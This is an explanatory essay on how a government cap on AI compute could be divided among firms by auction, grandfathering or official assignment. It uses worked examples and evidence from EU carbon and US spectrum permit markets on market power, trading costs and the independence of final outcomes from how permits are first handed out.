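# Auctions, grandfathering and administrative assignment of capped AI compute

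## A cap on AI compute and three ways to divide it

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computing power that all covered users together may use or own for advanced AI in a given period. Its supporters mostly want it for safety, because developers need huge amounts of computing power to build stronger models and a limit on the total should slow them down. If firms want more than the cap allows, whoever imposes it has to decide how to divide the permitted amount among them.

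Governments have divided up other scarce rights before, notably radio frequencies and permission to emit carbon dioxide. They have auctioned the rights, given them free to firms in proportion to past use, and had officials choose among applicants. An auction might favour the richest firms, free distribution might favour the earliest users, and official choice might favour firms with friends in government. Radio and carbon regulators have left decades of records that researchers can use to test these suspicions.

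### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training turns data into a model, and running the model, known as inference, happens each time somebody asks it a question. Both consist of very large numbers of simple arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP, so the most direct way to measure compute is to count those steps. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a model with half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for an average question and answer. At 2.5 billion questions a day, the paper's figure for OpenAI, that is roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷ operations, so a year of answering questions uses about as much compute as one of those runs.

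A regulator can also count chips. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". An H100 can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. Large jobs rarely reach the full rate. At 40 per cent of it, a thousand H100s perform about 10²⁴ operations in a month.

A law would have to specify how to measure a chip's speed and which chips count. Bornstein and Bedi rate the H100 at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is the figure for its general-purpose circuits. The figure for the specialised circuits that do most AI arithmetic is seven times as high. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, leaves out chips much weaker than the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

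Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The five laboratories' total is about 6 million, compared with Epoch AI's guess of 16 million in operation worldwide.

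*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people, mostly because of its physical properties. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and once it has spread nobody can take it back. A chip is a physical object that an inspector can count, a seller can refuse to ship, and only one person can have at a time. Very few firms make the best chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the large majority, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Serious AI work also needs thousands of chips in one place, and the power and cooling they require are hard to hide. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's account enough for some 1.5 million American homes.

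An inspector with access can count chips easily, but anyone else will find it much harder. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders cannot see how Google splits its chips between DeepMind and its other work. A permit system would therefore need audited figures. Sastry and colleagues also concede that compute is an imperfect measure of the risks that worry people. Some specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute, and better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed cap restricts AI less each year.

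### Thresholds, internal splits and totals

People use "compute cap" for at least three different rules, and only one of them creates anything to divide.

A threshold limits the size of each training run but not the total compute used. If the threshold is 10²⁴ operations, no firm may train a model with more than that, but each may train as many smaller models as it likes, and one firm's runs don't reduce what others may use. Thresholds that trigger duties instead of bans don't cap the total either. A threshold of this kind at 10²⁶ operations would allow any number of models above it, provided their developers met the duties. Epoch AI dates the first known model of that size to February 2025 and extrapolates to more than 200 by the start of 2030.

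An internal split limits how a firm may use its own compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a rule under which each frontier company would devote at least, say, 70 per cent of its compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that it publishes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, recast this as a ceiling of 15 per cent on research that makes models more capable. The firm in their illustration uses 64 per cent of its compute for such research, so it would have to move more than three quarters of that compute to other work. A company with a million H100-equivalents could still use 150,000 for capability research, and if it bought another million it could use 300,000 without reducing its rivals' allowances.

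An aggregate cap limits the combined compute of all firms. An extra block for one firm leaves one fewer for the others, so any such cap requires a way to allocate blocks.

Two of the best-known proposals set thresholds, and a third sets an aggregate cap. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil call the main provision of their 2023 draft treaty a global compute cap, but it is a threshold, banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and regulating those above 10²¹. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Under "Plan A", the recommended course in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* of July 2026, nations limit the growth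 of their total compute through what Rodriguez and Cox describe as cap-and-trade.

As of December 2026 no government or treaty body has an aggregate cap on AI compute in force, and none looks close. In September President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that even the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might be out of reach. Later that month six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". In November Anthropic's chief executive outlined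 legislation based on five principles (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). They include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but not a cap on total compute.

The closest existing laws to a compute cap are restrictions on building data centres. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions on data centres by August 2026, and New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium. A bill from Senator Sanders's office would halt construction of new AI data centres across the United States. Such measures stop new sites in particular places but don't limit total compute, because a firm can build elsewhere or put better chips into its existing data centres. A halt that covered every site and every chip upgrade would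 begin to work like an aggregate cap. It would also determine the allocation, since the owners of existing capacity would keep it.

### What a permit would allow

Under an aggregate cap, a compute permit is the right to use or own one unit of compute. Before distributing permits, the designers have to make several choices that affect who benefits almost as much as the method of distribution does.

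One design choice is whether a permit covers owning chips or using them. Ownership permits are simpler to enforce because inspectors can count chips without checking whether they are in use. Usage permits would be measured in something like chip-hours, and enforcing them would require records of what each machine did. Larsen and Dean sketch such a system for their own purpose. The company logs the chip type and hours for every workload and converts the hours to a common unit, and an independent auditor checks the result.

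The choice matters because the owners and the users of AI compute are largely different firms. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use. Giving out free permits in proportion to either past ownership or past use would seem to respect existing positions, but permits based on ownership would go largely to firms that rent out compute, while permits based on use would go to the firms that rent it from them.

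Designers must also choose whether to cap the compute used for training models, running them, or both. If the aim is to slow the arrival of more powerful models, training is the natural target. Bornstein and Bedi instead want to reduce energy use and leave more room for small companies. They would cap only the running of models for customers, because they fear that a blanket cap would damage research. But the same chips can train and run models, so a cap on only one activity needs auditors who can tell the two apart. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between them, on Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, and it could shift that balance without buying more chips.

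The regulator must also decide how long permits last. Annual permits let it redistribute compute often and correct mistakes, but a firm paying for a data centre in year one can't be sure it will be allowed to run it in year three. Long permits give that security but lock in the industry as it stood when they were issued. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most industries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a ten-year permit based on any one year's use would soon be out of date. The regulator can also choose whether to let holders save unused permits for later, which is known as banking in carbon trading. Banking helps a firm that needs little compute for two years and then a great deal for one big training run, but it also means that total use in a given year can exceed that year's issue.

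Finally, permits may or may not be tradable. If they are, a firm that receives too few can buy more, and one that receives too many can sell the surplus and keep the scarcity rent (the value a permit has only because the cap makes permits scarce). If they are not, each firm is limited to its initial allocation until the next distribution. Under a treaty, a government may be willing to let domestic firms trade with each other but unwilling to let permits leave the country.

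### Carbon allowances and radio licences

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. Its permit is the allowance, the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas. The authorities create a limited number each year, and under the 2023 revision of the law that number falls by 4.3 per cent a year from 2024. Allowances exist only as entries in an electronic registry. Some go to auction, others go free to industries that might otherwise move their production abroad. (Bornstein and Bedi list the EU among the systems that distribute allowances for free. That is true of part of the supply, but auctioning has been the default since 2013.)

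An operator measures its emissions over the calendar year, has an accredited verifier check the figure, and surrenders one allowance for each tonne by the end of the following September. The registry then cancels those allowances. A cement works that emitted 100,000 tonnes and holds 80,000 allowances has to buy 20,000 more. If it doesn't, it pays a penalty of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, which comes to at least €2 million, and it still owes the missing allowances. A works with spare allowances can sell them or keep them for later years.

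A spectrum licence, by contrast, lets the holder transmit on a stated band of frequencies, in a stated area, for a stated number of years and within limits on power. It also protects the holder against interference from others. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues these licences, and the law explicitly grants use of the airwaves, not ownership. Mobile licences commonly run for ten or fifteen years. The holder can usually expect renewal if it has built a network that reaches the required share of the population, and it can sell or lease the licence with the regulator's consent. Transmitting does not use the licence up, so the holder can keep using the same band until the licence expires.

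A permit to use compute for a year would resemble an allowance, which the holder uses up and must replace. A permit to own chips would be closer to a spectrum licence, which gives its holder a lasting position that it can defend and build on.

The carbon and spectrum markets also differ in how much their participants compete with one another. The EU carbon system covers thousands of installations in many industries, and a steelmaker gains little by depriving a power station of allowances. Mobile operators are few and compete for the same customers, so each has a reason to care how much spectrum its rivals get. The leading AI laboratories are much more like mobile operators. Carbon is still better for studying the long-term effects of free allocation, because the EU has kept records for two decades. Spectrum is better for studying rivalry between bidders. It also allows a comparison of allocation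 methods, because the FCC has at different times used comparative hearings, lotteries and auctions. That comparison is about as close to an experiment as this subject offers, though mobile telephones changed a great deal over the same period.

### The methods and the advantages to look for

In an auction, the state sells permits to the highest bidders and collects the money. Officials do not need to judge how any bidder plans to use its permits.

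Grandfathering gives firms free permits in proportion to their past use. A firm that used an amount *H* in a base period receives γ*H*, where γ is the cap divided by total use in that period. A common variant, benchmarking, replaces past use with the firm's output multiplied by an efficiency standard, so a firm doesn't receive more permits for having used compute inefficiently.

Under administrative assignment, officials decide who gets permits, either by judging or ranking applications or by serving them in order of arrival. Applicants pay little or nothing for the permit itself. Unless permits are first come, first served, applicants compete by persuading officials that they deserve one.

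To compare the methods, suppose a cap allows 10 blocks of compute a year, down from the 15 that firms use now. Four firms want permits, and each additional block is worth less to a firm than the one before.

| Firm | Blocks in use now | Yearly value of each successive block ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A, a rich incumbent | 9 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| B, a second incumbent | 6 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 |
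| C, an efficient newcomer with only $12 billion in cash | 0 | 11, 10, 9 |
| D, a well-connected newcomer | 0 | 5, 4, 3 |

An incumbent here is a firm that already operates at scale when the cap begins. The firms together want 21 blocks, so more than half of that demand must go unmet. Adding up the values of the blocks firms end up holding gives a rough score for any division. This score leaves out a lot, including safety and the price customers pay if one firm ends up with nearly everything, but it can measure the value lost by giving some firms a particular advantage.

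Each suspicion about the methods needs its own kind of evidence. Cases like firm C's would support the suspicion that auctions favor firms with more money. In such cases, a bidder would get more value from a block than the winner does, but loses because it can't raise the cash. Signs of this would include small bidders dropping out at prices their own plans could justify, or firms paying more for a permit than it could earn them in order to keep it from a rival. Rich firms winning auctions is weak evidence on its own, since they may win because they would make the best use of what they buy, and auctions are meant to favor such bidders.

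The main sign that incumbents are favored would be permits distributed according to past use even where newcomers would do more with them. Other signs would be fewer new firms after a cap begins, windfall profits for firms that received free permits, and firms inflating their use ahead of the base period to claim a larger share.

Political connections are the hardest to prove, because officials don't record them as a reason for granting a licence. The best evidence comes from comparing applicants who are alike in everything except their political ties, to see whether donors, heavy lobbyists or employers of former officials receive more. It is also informative if a firm's success changes after a change of government.

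In practice the three advantages tend to occur together. The largest AI companies are rich, established and well represented in Washington, so a finding that large firms did well under some method is consistent with all of the suspicions and doesn't favor any one of them. The invented firms were designed to separate these advantages. Real evidence is most useful where events have separated them too, as when a regulator changed its method while the applicants stayed much the same.

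## What a permit is worth and when its first holder matters

If all ten permits went to the uses worth most, firm A would hold four, B three, and C, the efficient newcomer, three. D would hold none, because its best block is worth only 5.

| Firm | Permits | Values of the blocks used | Total value | Worth of the permits at 6 each | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 34 | 24 | 10 |
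| B | 3 | 9, 8, 7 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 11, 10, 9 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| D | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10 | | 88 | 60 | 28 |

No other division of ten blocks gives a total above 88 (all values are in billions of dollars a year). The best uses left out are A's fifth block and B's fourth. Each is worth 6, so someone would pay up to 6 for an eleventh permit, and that makes 6 the price of a permit. (Any price from 6 to 7 would balance supply and demand, because the least valuable use that gets a permit is worth 7. The lower figure keeps the sums simple.)

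The cap has a cost that no method of distributing permits can remove. Without it, the four firms would run all 21 blocks they want, worth 135, so the cap destroys 47 of that value. It also creates a new asset, ten permits worth 6 each, and their total value of 60 is the scarcity rent. If the cap were 21 blocks, a permit would be worth nothing, because no firm would have to outbid another to get one.

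The choice of method mainly determines who gets the 60. An auction gives it to the treasury, while free permits give it to whoever receives them, including firms with no good use for compute. D could take a few permits and sell them for 6 each without using any compute itself. The firms have much more at stake in who receives the permits than the economy has in where the compute ends up. If A and B kept all ten blocks between them and C got nothing, the total could still reach 75, only 13 below the best possible.

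### Why an industry can profit from a cap

The table holds the value of each block fixed. In practice a block is worth what customers pay for the AI services it produces, and if every firm has less compute, there are fewer services to sell and their price goes up. A cap can therefore raise the industry's total profit at its customers' expense. Suppose that 15 blocks each bring in 10 a year and cost 8 to run, so the industry makes a profit of 30. If a cap cuts the number of blocks to 10 and the shortage pushes revenue per block up to 12, profit rises by a third to 40, even though the industry sells a third less. But if customers went without rather than pay that much, and revenue per block only reached 10.5, profit would fall to 25.

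Firms could in principle achieve the same thing by forming a cartel and agreeing to produce less. Cartels are illegal in most countries, and they tend to break down because each member does better by quietly producing more while the others hold back. A cap removes this difficulty because the state sets the quotas and its inspectors catch firms that exceed them.

André and de Castro (2015), in *Scarcity Climate Rents in Emissions Permit Markets with Oligopoly Competition*, work out when dearer permits pay for an individual firm. They model two firms that sell the same product and need permits to make it. When the price of a permit rises by one unit, a firm's profit changes by

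(revenue gained from the rival's cutback) + (free permits received) − (permits used).

The first term arises because permits also become more expensive for the rival, which then produces less, raising the product's price. The firm's own cutback adds nothing, because the firm had already chosen its most profitable output and a small change from there doesn't affect its profit. A monopolist gets nothing from this term because it has no rival. The other two terms are the gain on permits the firm got free and the extra cost of the permits it uses.

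In the simplest case, two identical firms have constant costs and face a straight-line demand curve, and each unit of output needs one permit. The first term then equals a third of the permits the firm uses. A firm therefore gains from a higher permit price if it receives more than two thirds of its permits free, even if it has to buy the rest, and loses if it receives none free. In André and de Castro's worked case, firms can cut emissions at a cost, and each firm's profit first falls and then rises as the permit price goes up. They also find that, under their assumptions, when one firm leads and the other responds, the two have no shared interest in pushing up the permit price unless they have received permits free.

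James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued much earlier, in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), that an industry facing regulation will prefer quotas to a tax that cuts output by the same amount. In the example, a tax of just over 6 a block would lead firms to run the same ten blocks as the permits do, but the government would collect about 60. Without a cap, Firm A earns 54 from nine blocks. Under the tax it would run four, worth 34, and keep about 10 after paying the tax. With a free quota of four blocks it would keep all 34. If the value of each block stays fixed, A therefore loses 20 under the quota and about 44 under the tax. If the price of AI services rises, the quota may leave A better off than it was without a cap.

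The quota also appeals to firms already in the business because it limits entry. A newcomer can enter a taxed industry by paying the tax, but to enter a closed quota system it must get a quota from an official or an existing holder. An auction works more like the tax, so an incumbent that has accepted a cap as inevitable will probably ask for free permits.

### The independence property

Who gets the 60 may not affect who ends up using the compute. Suppose officials gave all ten permits to D. It has no use worth more than 5 and can sell at 6, so it sells all ten. C buys three, A four and B three, the total is 88 as before, and D is 60 richer. If the officials had given every permit to A, or two or three to each firm, trade would have led to the same final allocation.

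The economists Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property. A permit system has it if the final outcome is cost-effective and doesn't depend on how the permits are first distributed. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that, under certain conditions, a polluter and its neighbour will reach an efficient result whichever of them holds the legal right. David Montgomery worked it out for permit markets in 1972.

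A little algebra gives the reason. Let a firm receive *r* permits free and use *u* of them, let *V*(*u*) be the value of that use, and let *p* be the permit price. The firm's profit is

*V*(*u*) + *p*(*r* − *u*).

A firm does best to use compute until one more block is worth exactly *p*, and *r* does not affect that decision. A free permit makes its owner richer, but using it costs as much as using a bought one, because the owner gives up the money it could have sold for.

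If this held everywhere, governments could hand out permits to win votes or placate opponents without wasting any compute. But the algebra rests on several premises, and each can fail.

This reasoning takes the price as given, which is reasonable only if there are many traders and none is big enough to move it. Suppose D again holds all ten permits but realises that it is the only seller. To sell all ten, it can charge at most 7 each, which brings in 70. If it sells only eight, it can charge 8 each, which brings in 64, and use the other two blocks itself for 5 and 4, making 73. D therefore keeps two permits. It gets 9 from two blocks that A and B would have used for 14, so the total value of the compute falls from 88 to 83.

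Robert Hahn proved the general result in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). *Permit markets with political and market distortions* (Dickson and MacKenzie, 2020) sets out a version with two dominant firms. Each chooses its purchases *x* so that one more permit is worth *p* + *xp*′ to it, where *p* is the price and *p*′ is the amount by which the price rises when the firm buys one more. A big buyer stops while another permit is still worth more to it than the price, because buying more would raise the price of all the permits it buys. For a big seller *x* is negative, and it keeps permits that are worth less to it than the price. The distortion disappears only if the firm starts with exactly the number of permits it will use, because *x* is then zero. The initial distribution therefore matters because it determines how much a big firm has to trade. In Dickson and MacKenzie's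 model, lobbying can even make the market more efficient, since a dominant buyer that wins extra free permits has fewer left to buy.

There are signs of this behaviour in the EU carbon market. Beat Hintermann's studies, cited by André and de Castro, conclude that the largest electricity producers may have found it profitable to push up the allowance price during the market's first 18 months. In *Auctioning Versus Grandfathering in Cap-and-Trade Systems with Market Power and Incomplete Information* (2015), Álvarez and André found that an auction can do better than free distribution only if it weakens the leading firm's hold on the resale market.

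Trade also has to be cheap. If D's use of a permit is worth 5 and A's is worth 7, a sale to A creates 2, so costs of 3 for brokers, lawyers and approvals would stop it. Actual fees tend to be modest. In RECLAIM, one of the best-documented cases, firms around Los Angeles traded permits to emit nitrogen oxides. Brokers there at first charged $150 a trade plus 3.5 per cent of its value, and a later survey put their fees at 1 to 3 per cent, according to Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*. But a firm also has to learn how the market works, find a partner and trust that the permits will arrive. One of RECLAIM's main brokers was sued repeatedly for failing to deliver permits that clients had paid for. By 2003, 12 per cent of facilities had never traded. In 2008 a US appeals court rejected the Clean Air Interstate Rule, intended as the largest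 cap-and-trade programme in the country's history, and wrote that low trading costs were hardly likely.

Buyers need cash as well as good uses. If C starts with no permits, it needs 18 to buy three but has only 12. It can buy two, and the third goes to A or B for a use worth 6 instead of 9, which reduces the total to 85. One free permit would fix this, because C could buy the other two with its 12. A loan could also fix it, since C's third permit would earn 9 and cost 6, but the lender would have to believe C's forecast.

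Another premise is that using a permit today doesn't earn a firm more free permits tomorrow. This fails whenever regulators update the base period. Fowlie and Perloff point out that in the US Nitrogen Oxide Budget Program, a firm's production in one period determined its allocation in the next, which gave it a reason to produce more. Suppose only A and B could earn future permits this way, and each block they used brought them future permits worth more than 3. A would then outbid C for a block worth 6 in itself to A, as its fifth, and 9 to C, as its third. In Costello and Grainger's model, firms that expect grandfathering overproduce even before the market exists, and the damage can exceed that of having no regulation at all.

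The algebra also describes a firm that cares only about profit and calculates it correctly. Real managers may feel that free permits are for the company's own use and that only bought ones cost money. Zaklan (2021), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, cites a study of Belgian manufacturers in the EU carbon market, who invested more in cutting emissions when their free allowances fell short of their emissions than when they had a surplus. According to the algebra, the size of the allocation should have made no difference. Anxiety can also make the allocation matter. Burtraw and McCormack (2017) note that firms that are new to a market or receive no free permits may worry that none will be for sale, and a firm with that worry has a reason to hoard.

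### Tests in pollution markets

It is hard to test whether emissions are independent of permit allocations, because regulators usually give the most free permits to the plants that have emitted the most, and those plants tend to keep emitting the most whatever they receive. Allocations and emissions will therefore be correlated even if the allocations have no effect. In *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, Fowlie and Perloff (2004) reported that allocations did influence emissions at RECLAIM's facilities, and warned regulators to allocate permits carefully. In a 2008 version that used a better method, they no longer found the effect. A journal published that version in 2013.

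The better method compared two groups of facilities that RECLAIM's regulators had created at random. The regulators feared that every firm would rush to balance its accounts on the same date, so they randomly assigned each facility to a yearly cycle starting in either January or July. A facility's free allocation fell at the start of its cycle, so from January to June the July group was still receiving the previous, higher amount, which gave it about 13 per cent more permits than it would have had in the January group. If free permits encouraged emissions, the July group should have emitted more in those months.

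In a simple comparison of 358 facilities between 1994 and 2003, 10 per cent more permits were associated with 4 to 5 per cent more emissions. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the random part of the difference in permits, they estimated that emissions were about 1 and 4 per cent lower, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The original correlation also disappeared in the data for 2001 to 2003, when every facility's allocation fell at the same rate and no longer reflected what regulators expected of each plant, though the data for those years are very noisy.

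This is decent evidence that the correlation was misleading, but it doesn't establish that the true effect is zero. The margin of error on one of the two main estimates includes the 4 per cent increase from the simple comparison. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary of the published article, also notes that the errors are too large to rule out every economically important effect. The lottery changed only the timing of permits, and each facility received the same total over the programme in either group. So the test can't show whether a generous allocation affects what a firm builds over ten years.

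The main results also leave out 27 electricity generators. Other researchers had found strong evidence that some generators used permit purchases to raise the price of electricity in California in 2000 and 2001. Including the generators doesn't change Fowlie and Perloff's finding. Still, after permit prices jumped in 2000, the regulator removed the generators from the market.

When the EU carbon market opened in 2005, the Spanish government gave each coal-fired generating unit free allowances in proportion to its past emissions divided by the square of its emissions rate. Cleaner units therefore got more than they would have based on past emissions alone, and dirtier units got less. In *Grandfathering and the endowment effect*, Reguant and Ellerman (2008) used about 65,000 daily observations of 36 units to test whether, after accounting for electricity prices, carbon costs and coal subsidies,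 the favoured units were more likely to run.

The number of allowances a unit received had no detectable effect on whether it ran. In the preferred estimate, having 10 per cent more allowances relative to past emissions lowered a unit's chance of running by less than a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly three points either way. The same data contain a more direct sign that operators reasoned as the algebra implies they should. An extra euro of carbon cost reduced a unit's chance of running by about as much as an extra euro on the electricity price raised it, even though operators had received most of their allowances free. This test assumes that, apart from the allocation, a unit's emissions rate has a linear effect on its chance of running.

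The largest change in allocation came in 2013, when the EU stopped giving free allowances to most power producers. Ten member states, most of them in eastern Europe, could continue to give them, and eight did. Zaklan used this difference in an article published in 2023, and the article's 2021 version compares 304 producers that lost their free allowances with 81 that could still receive them, from 2009 to 2017. Before matching, emissions at the first group fell by 9 to 13 per cent relative to the second, but the groups showed signs of having been on different paths before 2013. When Zaklan matched similar producers, the gap shrank to 5 to 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The larger producers replaced the lost allowances mainly by buying more.

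A drop of 5 to 8 per cent would matter if it were real, and the margin of error extends to a drop of about 17 per cent, so finding no significant effect is only moderately reassuring. Among the quarter of firms with the lowest emissions, Zaklan found a larger drop, of 14 to 19 per cent, and no significant increase in purchases. That would fit with trading costs or habits of mind affecting small firms, which together produce less than 1 per cent of the sector's emissions. Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reran the analysis with different choices. They reached the same conclusions for the sector as a whole and for larger firms, but mostly could not confirm the result for small ones. When they changed the definition of which firms had lost their allowances, most of the estimates changed sign.

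Together, the studies make it fairly likely that trading costs and confused managers do little harm in a large permit market, but none provides much evidence about a small one. Reguant and Ellerman assume that no firm could move the allowance price, because the market covers all of Europe. Fowlie and Perloff say that their data can't show whether an unequal allocation helps firms exercise market power. And most firms in these markets had no reason to care who bought their permits.

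### Rival laboratories as permit traders

A permit market for AI laboratories would have only a few large traders. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI has more than a quarter of the five leading laboratories' combined compute. If a cap covered mainly those five, each would move the price whenever it bought or sold a lot, so the assumption that traders take the price as given would not hold. A cap that also covered cloud customers, universities and companies running their own models would bring in more traders, though most of them would be small.

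The assumption that trading costs are low is more plausible. The laboratories would be exchanging blocks worth billions, and a fee of 3 per cent would prevent few worthwhile sales. Approval could be a bigger obstacle than fees, because a competition authority might take months to examine a large transfer between rivals. The big laboratories could probably raise the cash to buy permits, but a newcomer in C's position could not.

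A regulator would struggle to persuade laboratories that their present use will never count towards future permits. Their compute is growing so fast that any base year would soon look out of date, and they would expect the regulator to choose a new one. A laboratory that expects this has a reason to use a permit it would otherwise sell.

Rivalry is probably the biggest difference from the pollution markets. If A sells a permit to C, C can use the compute to win over A's customers. Suppose A's fifth block is worth 6 to A, and a third block is worth 9 to C. The sale would create a gain of 3, but if C's extra compute takes more than 3 from the rest of A's business, no price suits both firms. C's first block is worth 11 to C, so A would have to lose more than 5 elsewhere to refuse that sale. A is still pursuing profit in these cases, but its profit depends partly on what its rivals hold, which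 the algebra leaves out. Some executives might refuse at any price, because they believe the first firm to build a much stronger system will gain a lasting lead, or because they think the buyer is careless about safety. If A and B started with all the permits and both refused to sell to C, C would get nothing and the total would stay at 75 or below, so the initial distribution would determine who gets to use the compute.

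Refusing is not free, though, and incumbents may not keep it up. If B sells to C, B gets all the money while A suffers part of the harm, so each would prefer the other to do the refusing. With five or ten holders there is a fair chance that one of them sells. An anonymous exchange would make refusal harder still, because a seller who can't see the buyer can only keep a permit from C by not selling at all. (With so few traders, the seller might guess.)

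Rival laboratories already supply each other with compute. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory, DeepMind, competes with Anthropic. But at present Google can buy more chips to replace those it rents out. Under a binding cap on use, every block that went to Anthropic would be unavailable to DeepMind.

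## Auctions and the advantage of wealthy bidders

When only a few rival laboratories trade permits, resale may not correct a bad initial distribution. A government can try to get that distribution right by auctioning the permits to the highest bidders. These are often the firms that would make the best use of the permits, but a firm can also win because it has more cash than the others or wants to keep a competitor out.

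### Two auction formats

The EU sells carbon allowances several times a week in sealed-bid, uniform-price auctions. An exchange announces how many allowances are for sale and opens a bidding window. Each bidder states how many it wants and at what price, without seeing other bids, and can submit several bids at different prices. When the window closes, the exchange fills bids from the highest price to the lowest until the allowances run out. All winners pay the price of the lowest successful bid, including those who bid far more. The exchange cancels the sale if the bids don't cover the quantity on offer or if the resulting price is well below the ordinary market price.

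Suppose the four firms in the example all bid what each block is worth to them, and C has plenty of cash. The ten highest bids are C's 11, 10 and 9, A's 10, 9, 8 and 7, and B's 9, 8 and 7. Under the EU's rule, the price would be 7, the lowest winning bid. Some auctions instead charge the highest losing bid, which is 6 here, and the sums below use that rule.

A small bidder has little reason to bid less than its full value, because its own bid rarely sets the price. A large bidder can gain by bidding for fewer blocks. If A bids honestly, it pays 24 for four blocks worth 34 and keeps 10. If it bids for only three, B wins the tenth block with its bid of 6, and the highest losing bid, which sets the price, drops from 6 to 5. A then pays 15 for blocks worth 27 and keeps 12. The total value only falls from 88 to 87, but the state collects 50 instead of 60. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*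 (Montero, 2009) describes a model by Malueg and Yates in which every trader is large and buyers understate their demand for the same reason. The problem shrinks as the number of firms grows.

In 1994, the FCC adopted an ascending auction with many rounds for selling spectrum licences. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011) explain the rules in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*. All the licences are on sale at once, and none is sold until bidding has stopped on all of them, so a firm that finds one licence too expensive can switch to a similar one. Bidders have to bid on a minimum amount of spectrum in each round to stay eligible for later rounds, so they can't wait until the end to start bidding.

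In a clock auction, the auctioneer calls out a price, each firm says how many blocks it wants, and the price rises until the firms want no more than ten in total. This format would suit compute permits because they are interchangeable. The table shows how many blocks the firms would ask for, first if C has ample cash and then if it has only 12.

| Price per block | A | B | C, ample cash | C, only 12 | D | Total, C with ample cash | Total, C with only 12 |
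|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If C has ample cash, it keeps bidding for three blocks, and the bidding stops at a price of 6, when A gives up its fifth block and B its fourth. If C has only 12 to spend, it has already dropped to two blocks by then, so the bidding stops as soon as either A or B gives up a block, and the other gets the tenth block.

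A laboratory that needs four blocks for one big training run may have no use for two. To address this, some auctions accept all-or-nothing bids for a package. The economist Paul Milgrom, who helped design the FCC's auctions, has been working on something similar for compute. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) reported that Milgrom's firm and an exchange company were planning a market where a buyer could, for example, ask for an uninterrupted stretch of chip time or accept older chips at a lower price.

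### The case for auctions

Leo Herzel suggested selling radio licences in 1951, and Ronald Coase took up the idea in 1959. Governments were slow to follow. Hazlett and Munoz (2010) date the adoption of auctions to 1989 in New Zealand, 1991 in India and 1993 in the United States. Auctions then spread quickly, and by February 2001 the FCC had held 33 and raised over $40 billion, according to Cramton's *Spectrum Auctions*.

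The main argument for auctions is that officials don't know how much value a firm would get from a permit. Asking doesn't help, because every firm will say its own plans are the best. Officials can learn more from a bid, because the firm has to pay it. Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer led the team that advised on Britain's sale of third-generation (3G) mobile licences in 2000. In *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2002), they recall hearing beforehand that one of the three smaller licences was worth a little less than the other two, but the bidding showed otherwise.

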